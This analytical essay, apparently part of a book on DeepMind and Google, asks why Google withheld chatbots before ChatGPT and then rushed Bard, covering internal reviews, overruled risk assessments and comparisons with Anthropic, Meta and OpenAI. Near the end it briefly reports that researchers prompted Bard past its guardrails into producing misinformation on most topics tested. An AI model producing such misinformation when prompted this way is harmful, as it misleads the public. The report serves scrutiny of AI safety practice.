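His other answers show his enthusiasm for scientific research. He was proudest of AlphaFold because of its benefit to science. When Fulterer asked which current research was most promising, he named nuclear fusion first, then mathematics and quantum chemistry. This was two months after ChatGPT's release, when journalists were asking him mostly about it.

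But safety also came up. Fulterer suggested to him that Google and DeepMind had held back over safety concerns, and asked if they were now under pressure to respond. He didn't dispute the premise. He considered false answers harmless in a chatbot meant for entertainment but serious in one giving medical advice, and said that nobody could test a learning system completely. The conversation therefore supports two explanations. They are compatible, because someone who thinks a technology is unreliable and doesn't expect much demand for it has little reason to release it.

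### No plan, or a plan refused?

DeepMind may have considered releasing its language models and decided against it, or it may never have planned a release, in which case the question hardly arose. An outsider would see a paper and no product either way, but the difference matters for judging DeepMind. If it turned down a launch because of the risks, it showed restraint, but if it was busy with something else, we can't tell whether it would have.

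Internal records from before 30 November 2022 could settle whether DeepMind was trying to build a chatbot. If it was planning a release, there should be a product manager, an estimate of the cost of serving users, a request to Google for computing power, or a list of faults to fix by a certain date. If someone then refused, there should be a proposal and a reply rejecting it. Minutes of the review committee would be especially useful, because the only discussion it is known to have had was about whether to publish Chinchilla. If DeepMind had no plan, none of these records would exist, and the researchers' notes would be about experiments and papers.

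DeepMind's internal plans are not public, but some of what it published suggests it had no plan for a chatbot product. Kavukcuoglu said in December 2021 that a commercial product was not the focus. DeepMind chose Sparrow's rules to test a training method, and the best version would have been expensive to offer to many users. According to The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*, DeepMind also suggested that Sparrow could help train other chatbots to be safer and more useful, which is a purpose for a research tool.

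There is some weaker evidence on the other side. The model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla state that DeepMind would not make the models public, so someone had at least considered whether to release them. Before ChatGPT appeared, Irving gave Sparrow's flaws as the reason for not deploying it. And a former DeepMind researcher who left in 2023 to start a company told Smith that there was "a lot of worry around releasing something to users that's not perfect". The remark was about a "large listed organisation", which sounds more like Google than DeepMind, and it may describe the period after ChatGPT. Still, such worry can stop people from making plans in the first place.

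DeepMind's lack of a release plan was also partly a choice. From June 2020, its leaders could see OpenAI selling access to a language model, and from the end of that year they had a stronger one, Gopher. They knew a release was possible without needing a meeting about it. They could have changed course at any point in the next two years, but they stayed focused on research.

It is more likely that DeepMind never planned to launch Gopher or Chinchilla than that somebody cancelled a plan to do so. Sparrow is less clear, because it was much closer to a usable product and Irving gave a reason for withholding it. By March 2023, Hassabis was saying that Sparrow would be released more widely that year, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). But in January he had told Fulterer that his company was still working out what its product would have to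 be able to do before public release. He may have meant Sparrow or the chatbot that Google was preparing. Either way, his remark suggests that the company did not have a finished product waiting for permission to launch.

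## Which explanation survives a comparison with other laboratories?

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, like DeepMind, had chatbots in 2022. Their situations were different enough to help distinguish between the three explanations.

If safety concerns were the reason, the most worried laboratories should have held back their models, whatever their business, and a rival's launch should have made little difference. If the reason was the risk to reputation and search revenue, companies with a famous name or a search engine should have held back while start-ups released. If the reason was strategic, a laboratory should have released a chatbot when it needed users, either for money or for its research.

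### Anthropic held back with no search business to protect

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic* that the choice was difficult for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who knew that releasing Claude could make his company of about 50 people rich and famous.

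Amodei has given two reasons why Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the company was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. In The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), a podcast transcript, he mentioned only the race. Anthropic waited until someone else released a chatbot and then released its own, since "the arms race has kicked off".

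He said all this after ChatGPT's release, when it made Anthropic look good. But Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, and Perrigo put the likely loss at billions of dollars. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "installment costs" for commitments that later burden the party that made them. Such a commitment is better evidence of motive than a statement. DeepMind's restraint is weaker evidence of this kind, because Hassabis had not expected a chatbot to spread so fast and probably did not think he was giving up much.

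Anthropic's case shows that concern for safety can be enough to keep a chatbot private. However, Anthropic generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it feared speeding up the field. DeepMind did not behave as if it shared that fear, since it published such research in its Chinchilla paper.

### Meta released with a famous name to lose

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public web page for adults in the United States. It had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and could search the web and store notes about earlier conversations. Meta also released the model's weights and code.

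In Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Shuster, Xu and colleagues explained that they wanted the public involved because conversations with paid workers are expensive to collect in large numbers and may not reflect what ordinary people want to talk about. They knew that some users would be hostile, and cited Microsoft's Tay as an example. According to the paper, users had to acknowledge that the chatbot could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it into offensive ones.

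BlenderBot 3 soon made racist comments. Fortune (2022) quoted Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, as saying it was "painful" to see some of the replies, but she defended public demonstrations as important. Meta left the chatbot up. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later called the chatbot boring "because it was made safe", according to the Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. For example, it changed the subject if a user asked about religion.

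Meta worried about bad publicity too. Before publishing research, employees had to answer questions about how outsiders might misinterpret it, and public relations staff reviewed some projects. So a large company could fear for its reputation and still release a chatbot. But Google had more to lose than Meta if its chatbot got facts wrong. Such mistakes could make people doubt Google's search results, while Meta had no search engine and sold advertisements beside people's posts.

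Meta's demonstration of Galactica went worse. The model's training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta withdrew the demonstration on 17 November 2022 after an outcry over the model's false and sometimes offensive output. Pineau said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that people had judged a research project as a product, and that Galactica hallucinated less than other models.

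Meta removed only Galactica's web page. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out that anyone could still get the code. Removing the page protected casual users from being misled, which was Pineau's stated reason, and also stopped the supply of embarrassing screenshots. Three months later, Meta made researchers apply for access to its next language model, Llama. LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta over Galactica. Bad publicity had made the company more cautious, but it still released the model.

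### OpenAI released on a rumour

OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, a Reuters article based partly on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman told his staff to release one quickly, and one of the four sources recalled that they suddenly had a fortnight to do it.

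Anthropic had a chatbot, but the rumour that the company was about to release it was false, according to *Book review*'s account of Mallaby's biography.

*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, an early 2023 New York Times column reprinted in Khaleej Times, also mentions the fear of being upstaged, but doesn't name Anthropic. It adds that executives hoped to use feedback on an older model to improve GPT-4. Some employees doubted that the chatbot would succeed, since BlenderBot had flopped and Meta had just withdrawn Galactica. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article reporting that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn and returned to it after more specialised products failed to catch on inside the company. These accounts could all be true, since the failed alternatives would explain why OpenAI went back to the chatbot and the rumour would explain the hurry.

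OpenAI also had less to lose than Google. A Google employee told The Washington Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for", so it could get away with more.

| Laboratory | Conduct before December 2022 | Safety | Reputation and search | Research strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Withheld Sparrow | Fits | Fits, through Google | Fits |
| Anthropic | Withheld Claude | Fits | Does not fit | Fits: wanted Claude for research |
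| Meta | Released BlenderBot 3 and Galactica | Fits poorly: knew the faults | Fits only if search mattered more than reputation | Fits: research needed the public |
| OpenAI | Released ChatGPT | Fits poorly: knew the faults | Fits: little to lose | Fits: wanted feedback |

The research strategy explanation fits every row, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost anything a laboratory does can be described as its strategy. The safety explanation has a similar weakness. It is circular to say that Meta and OpenAI released their models because they cared less about safety if the only evidence that they cared less is the release.

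Four cases prove very little. If a coin toss decided whether each laboratory had some irrelevant trait, there would be a one in eight chance that the trait separated the two that held back from the two that released. Someone who tried ten such traits would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one that did. The cases also weren't independent, since OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. And the table would omit any laboratory that built a chatbot and told nobody.

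### The test by timing

Comparing Google with itself a few weeks later avoids some of these problems, because its size, products and managers stayed the same, as did the known risks. DeepMind's researchers had described the false statements, stereotypes and toxic language in 2021, and nobody found a fix for them between November 2022 and February 2023. Yet in that time Google went from telling its staff that the technology wasn't ready for a broad launch to announcing Bard.

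The competition did change, and in Mallaby's words, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days, and Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI. Other companies reacted too. Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products, and Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, was preparing a chatbot for March.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Google was simply waiting for its chatbot to become safe enough. A defender of Google could fairly reply that its launch would now add less misuse, since anyone who wanted a chatbot to write spam could already use ChatGPT. But that reply doesn't apply to false answers, because Google could reach far more people than OpenAI, including people who had learned to trust it.

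### A simple decision rule

The change can be written as a rule. A company holds its chatbot back while

r + w·h > p·s

The left side is the damage from releasing, where r is the expected damage to the company's reputation, h is the expected harm to other people, and w is the weight the company gives that harm relative to its own losses. The right side is the expected loss from waiting, where p is the chance that a rival releases first and s is what the company then loses by not releasing.

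The example below uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. In it, releasing a model does 30 units of harm to the company's reputation and 40 units to other people, while not releasing one after a rival's launch does 100 units of harm to the company.

| Situation | r + w·h | p·s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT, w = 0.5, p = 0.2 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 20 | Hold back |
| After ChatGPT, w = 0.5, p = 1 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 100 | Release |
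| After ChatGPT, w = 1, p = 1 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 100 | Release |
| After ChatGPT, w = 2, p = 1 | 30 + 80 = 110 | 100 | Hold back |

With w at 0.5, the company switches from holding the chatbot back to releasing it when p passes 0.5, even though the model is no safer than before. Once the rival has launched, the company would keep the chatbot private only if w·h exceeded 70, three and a half times its original value of 20. Even a company that cared about harm to strangers as much as its own losses would release it. To hold back, it would have to give that harm more than 1.75 times as much weight as its own losses, or have a much more dangerous model.

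Anthropic may have faced such a model in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release despite fierce competition because the model was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. In the rule, h was very large, and the limited access probably reduced s as well. The harms that DeepMind documented in 2021 were far milder and much less likely to outweigh a threat to Google's main business.

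Anthropic's first delay shows that a company with a high w may still release its model. Much of the harm Amodei feared would have come from a release starting a race. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, that part of h disappeared, so Anthropic could release Claude without caring any less about safety. The timing test therefore can't distinguish a company that ignores harm from one that mainly fears starting a race. But Dean and Pichai had talked to Google's staff about errors, bias and the company's reputation, and a rival's launch didn't resolve any of those concerns.

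The rule depends on what managers believe p to be, so a false rumour about Anthropic was enough to hurry OpenAI. OpenAI's launch then removed any doubt for Google. Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. "I don't want us to be in this impossible prisoner's dilemma," he told Perrigo.

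### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats r and s as fixed, but ChatGPT also gave Google new information about both. In mid-November, Meta had withdrawn Galactica after three days because people were appalled by its errors. Two weeks later, ChatGPT made the same kind of errors and people loved it. If that persuaded Google's managers that users would forgive mistakes, r fell. In the invented example, cutting r from 30 to 10 means the company releases once p passes 0.3. If the managers, like Hassabis, had not expected so many people to want a chatbot, s rose.

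Google's reversal may have been partly a reasonable response to evidence and partly fear of a rival. Timing alone can't separate the two, since Google learned of the evidence and the threat in the same few weeks. But Google learned nothing from either about how much harm a chatbot would do.

The rule also leaves out what a company gains from a release even without rivals. OpenAI wanted feedback for GPT-4. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to found Character.AI, told The Washington Post that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used feedback from its users to improve the product. Such gains belong on the right side of the rule, and a laboratory that judges its success by its papers may hardly notice them.

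A more serious problem is that the rule assumes a single decision-maker, whereas a DeepMind chatbot would have needed the agreement of two groups with different things to lose. The search revenue was Google's, so suppose that only 10 of the 100 units in s would have fallen on DeepMind. With the other numbers unchanged, DeepMind would have held back even after a rival's launch, because 50 is more than 10. Since both groups had to agree, DeepMind's refusal would have been enough to prevent a release.

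That fits what happened to the models, since Google announced Bard on the basis of its own LaMDA while DeepMind did not release Sparrow. Fear for its reputation and its search business therefore best explains why Google was cautious and why its caution ended so suddenly. The comparison leaves more room for the strategic explanation at DeepMind, because ChatGPT threatened Google's income far more directly than it threatened a research laboratory. This difference did not last. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT appeared, around the time that Google put him in charge of both laboratories.

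## How did Google go from caution to Bard in ten weeks?

In early December 2022, Jeff Dean told Google's staff that chatbots weren't ready for a broad launch. He also sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of Google executives reviewing plans for a series of AI launches. The council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release to discuss products Google hoped to show at its May conference, according to a January 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times. These included an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the app in which a few outsiders could already talk to LaMDA about dogs.

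Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer and another member of the council, told its executives at a meeting that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, also a reprint from The New York Times, describes the meeting. Jen Gennai, who attended, ran Responsible Innovation, the group that checked Google's products against its AI Principles. She later told her staff what Walker had said, in a recording that the newspaper reviewed. By her account, he told the executives that this was the company's priority, then said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some answered that they would keep to their safety standards.

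Walker did ask for concerns, but only after telling the executives what the company had decided to do.

### The code red

Later that month, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", which they compared to pulling a fire alarm. A memo and an audio recording they had obtained showed that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups and was holding a series of meetings on AI strategy. Until the May conference, Google was moving staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release new AI products. Trust and Safety deals with abuse of Google's services, so some of the people who would normally look for problems in a product were now helping to release products by a deadline, though their new work may have included making the prototypes safer.

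Pichai denied having declared a code red. "I did not issue a code red," he said in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast transcript, although he allowed that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. He agreed that he had told teams to move with urgency. The memo and the recording are evidence of the reassignments, regardless of who first used the phrase. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, understood that for many employees the code red meant that promotions and bonuses now depended on meeting a goal related to AI. If he was right, this personal incentive to ship something would have mattered more than the phrase itself.

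Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also joined several meetings in December at Pichai's invitation, according to Khaleej Times. They had spent little time at Google since giving up their daily roles in 2019 and had not been very involved with the search engine. At the meetings, they reviewed the company's plans for AI products, approved some, and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into Search. Pichai described their involvement more casually on Hard Fork, saying that both were active board members, that he had had a few meetings with them, and that Brin had been "hanging out with our engineers for a while now".

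It isn't clear how much difference the founders made. Pichai called them in, so he had presumably already decided that Google needed to move faster. But their approval would have made it harder for anyone lower down to argue that the company should wait.

### The Green Lane

The January article drew on an internal slide presentation in which Google planned to unveil more than 20 products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. That was far more than its existing reviews could handle quickly, so Google set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", under which it pushed the groups responsible for fairness and ethics to approve AI products sooner.

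When Newton asked him about this on Hard Fork, Pichai replied that many parts of a big company moving at once create bottlenecks, and that he was trying to remove bureaucracy while keeping the work on privacy and safety. That is a reasonable defence of a fast track. If ten weeks of a twelve-week review are spent waiting in a queue, Google could save most of that time without making anyone less safe.

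The plan went beyond shortening review queues. Google would also find ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology. Greater efficiency alone would not have required Google to accept more risk.

The presentation partly shows what recalibrating meant. Google made accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation priorities for the search demonstration. For other products, it would try only to reduce hateful, dangerous or misleading output, for example by blocking certain words, not to eliminate it. It listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks. Courts and regulators can punish a company over all three, whereas most of the harms DeepMind's researchers had listed in 2021, such as stereotypes and bad advice, affect users.

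Google had also compared its tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content with the figures OpenAI reported for its own. Google's tools were worse in every category, and less accurate than people. This seems to conflict with James Manyika's claim in September that people had flagged hardly any of LaMDA's replies as toxic. But even a weak filter will do well if few users are trying to provoke the chatbot, and a public launch would bring in many more who were.

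In December, Gennai told her group that it might have to compromise to release products faster, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Google scored each product's readiness for the public in several categories. In some, such as child safety, engineers still had to reach 100%. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said the company might not need to reach 99%, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough.

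Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated these scores. If they were the percentage of tests a product passed, lowering the required score from 99% to 80% would allow twenty times as many failures. But Gennai was thinking aloud about what might be acceptable, and the article does not give the score Bard needed or received.

Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided to call the new products "experiments", hoping the public would forgive their faults.

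On 20 January 2023, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Pichai told employees that the cuts would align the company's people with its highest priorities. The responsible AI team lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programmes. There is no evidence that Google singled the team out, but the cuts left the company with fewer reviewers when it was asking them to approve more products in less time.

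### A telescope and a missing phone

In early February, Pichai promised investors that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon", according to Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. Google announced Bard on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. The next day, Microsoft was due to present a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology.

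Microsoft had been preparing for longer than Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided over the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, according to the New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today. So when Microsoft held its event, it had something a limited number of people could try, while Google had only a blog post.

That post, *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), introduced Bard as an "experimental conversational AI service" that would go to trusted testers first and to the public in the coming weeks. Pichai suggested using it to explain the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, and the post included a short animation of Bard doing so. Google also advertised Bard with an animation on Twitter. Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures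 of a planet outside our solar system.

The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system in 2004, and the James Webb telescope, which Bard had credited, only went into space in 2021. Fortune (2023) pointed out that astronomers do use the Webb telescope to identify such planets, so the false statement sounded plausible, as hallucinations usually do. Google's staff could have caught the error with a single search, but apparently nobody checked the answer before the company advertised it.

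Reuters found the mistake on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google held a presentation in Paris. Google gave no details there of how or when it would add Bard to its main search engine, and one presenter had to skip a demonstration because somebody had mislaid the phone, according to Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*.

Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day. The company lost about $100 billion in market value, according to *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*, a Reuters report carried by RTÉ. Computing put the loss at $160 billion, perhaps because it included later falls.

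Dean and Pichai had warned in December that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt OpenAI. The fall in the share price seems to support them, since ChatGPT constantly made similar errors with little consequence. But investors were also reacting to a dull presentation a day after Microsoft's, and Reuters expected the episode to feed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Some of the $100 billion loss therefore came from Google seeming slow, but we can't work out how much from the share price because everything happened within about a day.

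Google had advertised the chatbot before it began testing with its trusted testers. A spokesperson said the error showed how important rigorous testing was, and that the company was starting it with those testers that week.

### What Google's employees thought

Google employees complained on Memegen, an internal forum for jokes. One post called the launch of Bard and the layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic" and asked Pichai to return to long-term thinking. Another popular post read, "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us." CNBC first reported the posts, and Computing summarised its report.

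Most of these posts were about competence and embarrassment. Employees worried that Google looked frightened, and several were angry about the layoffs. Others objected to the product itself. In February someone wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Bloomberg reported that nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and that many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

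Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, took questions at an all-staff meeting on 2 March, according to *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), which drew on a CNBC report. One employee asked why Google would apply language models first to search, which is about finding true information, when they are good at producing human-sounding text but bad at keeping to the facts. Krawczyk replied, "Bard is not search," and called it a creative companion and a "collaborative A.I. service".

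When asked about the "demoralizing" demonstration, he said Bard had not launched and Google was still testing it. Another employee called the effort a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy. Pichai disagreed because Google had been working on AI for a long time.

If Bard was a companion for brainstorming, a wrong answer mattered less, and Google could release it without first fixing the problem Dean had described in December. But Google had introduced Bard with a factual question about astronomy, and people go to Google for facts. Krawczyk admitted, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search."

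### Why LaMDA and not Sparrow?

DeepMind's Sparrow already had some features Bard needed, including the ability to show evidence beside its answers. Evidence might not have prevented Bard's telescope error, but it would have given whoever made the advertisement something to check.

Pichai wrote in his announcement that Google was using a "lightweight" version of LaMDA because it required much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more users and get more feedback. He did not give its size or mention Sparrow. The best version of Sparrow generated eight candidate replies with a model of 70 billion parameters. A single reply from a model with, say, 10 billion parameters would take about one fifty-sixth as much computation. The Decoder also noted that Google's costs in general matter when a service might face hundreds of millions or even billions of queries a day.

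Cost can't be the whole reason, because Google could have run Sparrow with one reply at a time or trained a smaller version. The rest is guesswork, but Google probably chose LaMDA because it had only weeks left and its own engineers knew the system. They had built LaMDA, fitted it with filters, tried it in Google Assistant and run it in a public app. Sparrow was an experiment from a separate laboratory in London, and its own researchers considered its rules too few for real use. Hassabis, meanwhile, was considering a separate private trial of Sparrow.

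On Hard Fork, Pichai gave caution as a second reason for using the small model. Google had stronger models, including PaLM, but he thought it important not to release one to the public before the company could handle it well. He compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars.

A weaker model is probably less useful to someone writing spam or malicious code, but it isn't any more truthful. Size had made little difference to how well the facts supported LaMDA's statements, so choosing a small model did nothing about the fault that worried employees most. Pichai wasn't cautious for long, either. In the same interview, published ten days after Bard opened, he said that Google would upgrade it to PaLM "pretty soon", perhaps by the time the podcast appeared. Ten days is a short time to discover how people will misuse a product, even if it's long enough for feedback to improve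 it.

### The risk assessment

Before opening Bard to the public in March, Google asked its employees to try it. One concluded that it was "a pathological liar", according to screenshots that Bloomberg reviewed. Another asked how to land a plane and found that Bard's advice would often lead to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

Google's handling of its formal review matters more than those alarming examples. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that two members of Gennai's team evaluated Bard's risks in March and recommended that Google block the release. The reviewers believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. The same people said Gennai then changed the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she had overruled an evaluation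 finding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

The New York Times and Bloomberg reported the story separately, within about two weeks of each other, and they agree on the main point. But they may have spoken to some of the same people, and neither named them.

Gennai disputed parts of this. She told The New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks and harms to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the expanded risk analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google similarly said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

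Much of both accounts could be true. Gennai could have added new risks to the list while lowering the severity of those already on it. She did not deny removing the recommendation, and her explanation that reviewers should not have made one suggests that she did remove it. The main disagreement is over whether the reviewers' assumptions were wrong, and judging that would require comparing the two versions of the document.

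Executives also normally have the last word. At DeepMind, for example, Lila Ibrahim's committee referred its disagreements to the company's leaders. A reviewer's job is to find risks, and someone else has to weigh them against the benefits. The reviewers could have been too cautious about a chatbot that would start with a waiting list, when anyone could already use ChatGPT. Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

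Deleting a recommendation is different from overruling it, though. If Gennai sent the leaders a list of risks without her reviewers' conclusion, they may have approved Bard without knowing that the people who had studied it most closely wanted to stop it. She described the leaders as coming from product, research and business, and did not mention anyone from safety having a vote.

In December, Google's leaders had hoped only that the word "experiment" would make the public more forgiving. By March, Gennai was also giving it as the reason reviewers could not recommend against a launch. Google could have called almost any first version of a chatbot an experiment, so on her reading reviewers would have had a say only after the product was out.

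Bard did get a review, although two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were some cloud deals and products, and work on sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. Research papers also had to be reviewed, so Google's rules could require a review of a paper describing a chatbot but not of the chatbot itself.

Staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products told Bloomberg that Google had instructed them not to get in the way or try to kill any of the generative AI tools in development. Some said speaking up had become futile. Google's spokesman answered that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher at Google who had written about the privacy and security risks of very large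 models, resigned early in 2023. He complained of "research censorship" and called the release of such models "premature deployment".

Other employees welcomed the change. Before the code red, one former employee said, Google's engineers found it so hard to get access to the company's best models that they often experimented with other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had seen Google's leaders refuse to release Meena, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Keeping a model away from the company's own engineers does little for public safety, so Google was right to drop at least some of its restrictions in those months.

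Microsoft, Google's competitor, was under the same pressure. In March, Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote to colleagues that it was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about problems the company could fix later, and that the gap between winning and losing was sometimes a matter of weeks. In the middle of that month, Microsoft laid off the last members of one of its ethics teams, though Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

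### Bard opens

Google began letting the public use Bard on 21 March, six weeks after the announcement. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* invited people in the United States and Britain to sign up, and said the company would admit them gradually and add more countries and languages later. Google capped the number of exchanges in each conversation to keep Bard helpful and on topic. A "Google it" button suggested search queries and opened Search in a new tab, so people could check Bard's answers. Bard often showed several drafts of an answer, which might have reminded users that none was definitive.

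This time Google pointed out an error itself, in the post, which showed Bard recommending indoor plants and getting one plant's scientific name wrong. Google also warned that Bard could present false information confidently and reproduce stereotypes. Pichai told staff to expect that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Something minor soon went wrong when Bard called Google a monopoly and asked the government to break it up.

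These limits were real but much looser than those of AI Test Kitchen the previous summer. Google was now letting people from a waiting list in two countries talk to a version of LaMDA about almost anything.

Bard got a lukewarm response. Kevin Roose, Newton's co-host on Hard Fork, noted that screenshots of Bard had not filled his Twitter feed the way screenshots of ChatGPT had, and many people who tried both preferred ChatGPT.

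### How rushed was it?

Google rushed the announcement. It presented Bard before outsiders had tested it, included an unchecked answer, and followed up with an event that added little. Google probably chose 6 February because Microsoft had an event on the 7th.

The case against the March opening is weaker. Google had been working on LaMDA for about two years and had already trained it to avoid unsafe replies. Outsiders then tested Bard for six weeks, whereas OpenAI's staff had about two weeks' notice to release ChatGPT. Google mostly rushed the decision to release a chatbot. After two years of refusing to let even a few researchers talk to its chatbots, it offered one to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release, over its own reviewers' objections.

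Google launched Bard with a disclaimer, without having solved hallucination. Getting facts right was the main obstacle Dean had named in December, at least for anything like search. In April, the television interviewer Scott Pelley asked Pichai whether Bard was making things up. Pichai said that this was expected, because "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem", and that people were still debating whether it could be solved, according to Fortune (2023).

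Pichai would probably say instead that Google had learned something. He told Hard Fork that the enthusiasm for ChatGPT had surprised many people at Google, and that the company had perhaps looked harder than users did at where such models go wrong. That is a respectable reason to change one's mind about whether people want a chatbot. But when Roose asked how much of Bard's absence in 2022 was due to safety and how much to the product, Pichai began, "It's tough to say", then talked about how difficult it is to build a product that people want. If safety had been the main reason, he could easily have said so, and it would have reflected well on Google.

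The evidence on harm from Bard's first weeks is mostly about what people could make it write. On 5 April, Prakash (2023) reported in *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* that a research group had found that Bard, given the right prompts, would produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics. The guardrails Google had promised did poorly, but the finding is about people who set out to get false stories. Those people could have tried ChatGPT instead, which by then had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

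Neither Bloomberg nor The New York Times described anyone who was harmed by following Bard's advice, on diving or anything else. This is only mildly reassuring, because their articles appeared within a month of Bard's release, when relatively few people had access, and people who act on a bad medical answer rarely report where it came from. The clearest damage in those months was to Alphabet's share price and to the standing of Google's own reviewers. The damage to Google's reputation does not seem to have lasted. By May 2026, its chatbot, renamed Gemini, had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

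## Why did Google merge its two laboratories, and what became of DeepMind's caution?

Bard opened to a lukewarm response in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google had two laboratories that could train a stronger model, but each was building its own. On 20 April, Pichai announced that he was merging the two laboratories.

### Two laboratories and one supply of chips

Hassabis later gave a shortage of computing power as a main reason for the merger. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two separate attempts to build one of the world's strongest models. He added that running two groups was "getting complicated".

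The formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gives a rough estimate of how much pooling the chips could improve a model. If a laboratory always chooses the best model size for C training operations, the avoidable part of its loss (everything above the constant E) is proportional to C^(−0.15), because αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15. If two groups with equal computing power combine it, C doubles and the avoidable loss is multiplied by 2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.90. The joint model would therefore have about 10% less avoidable loss than either group could reach alone.

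By the same formula, going from Gopher to Chinchilla cut avoidable loss by about 19%, so the merger offered roughly half that improvement without any new discovery. The two groups' actual budgets were surely unequal, but they could also stop repeating each other's failed experiments.

The case against merging was that separate teams sometimes discover that the accepted method is wrong. DeepMind had done so in 2022, when it tested OpenAI researchers' advice on model size. A single project is more likely to repeat one mistake everywhere. But this argument is strongest when a company has the resources for two serious attempts, and Hassabis thought Google didn't.

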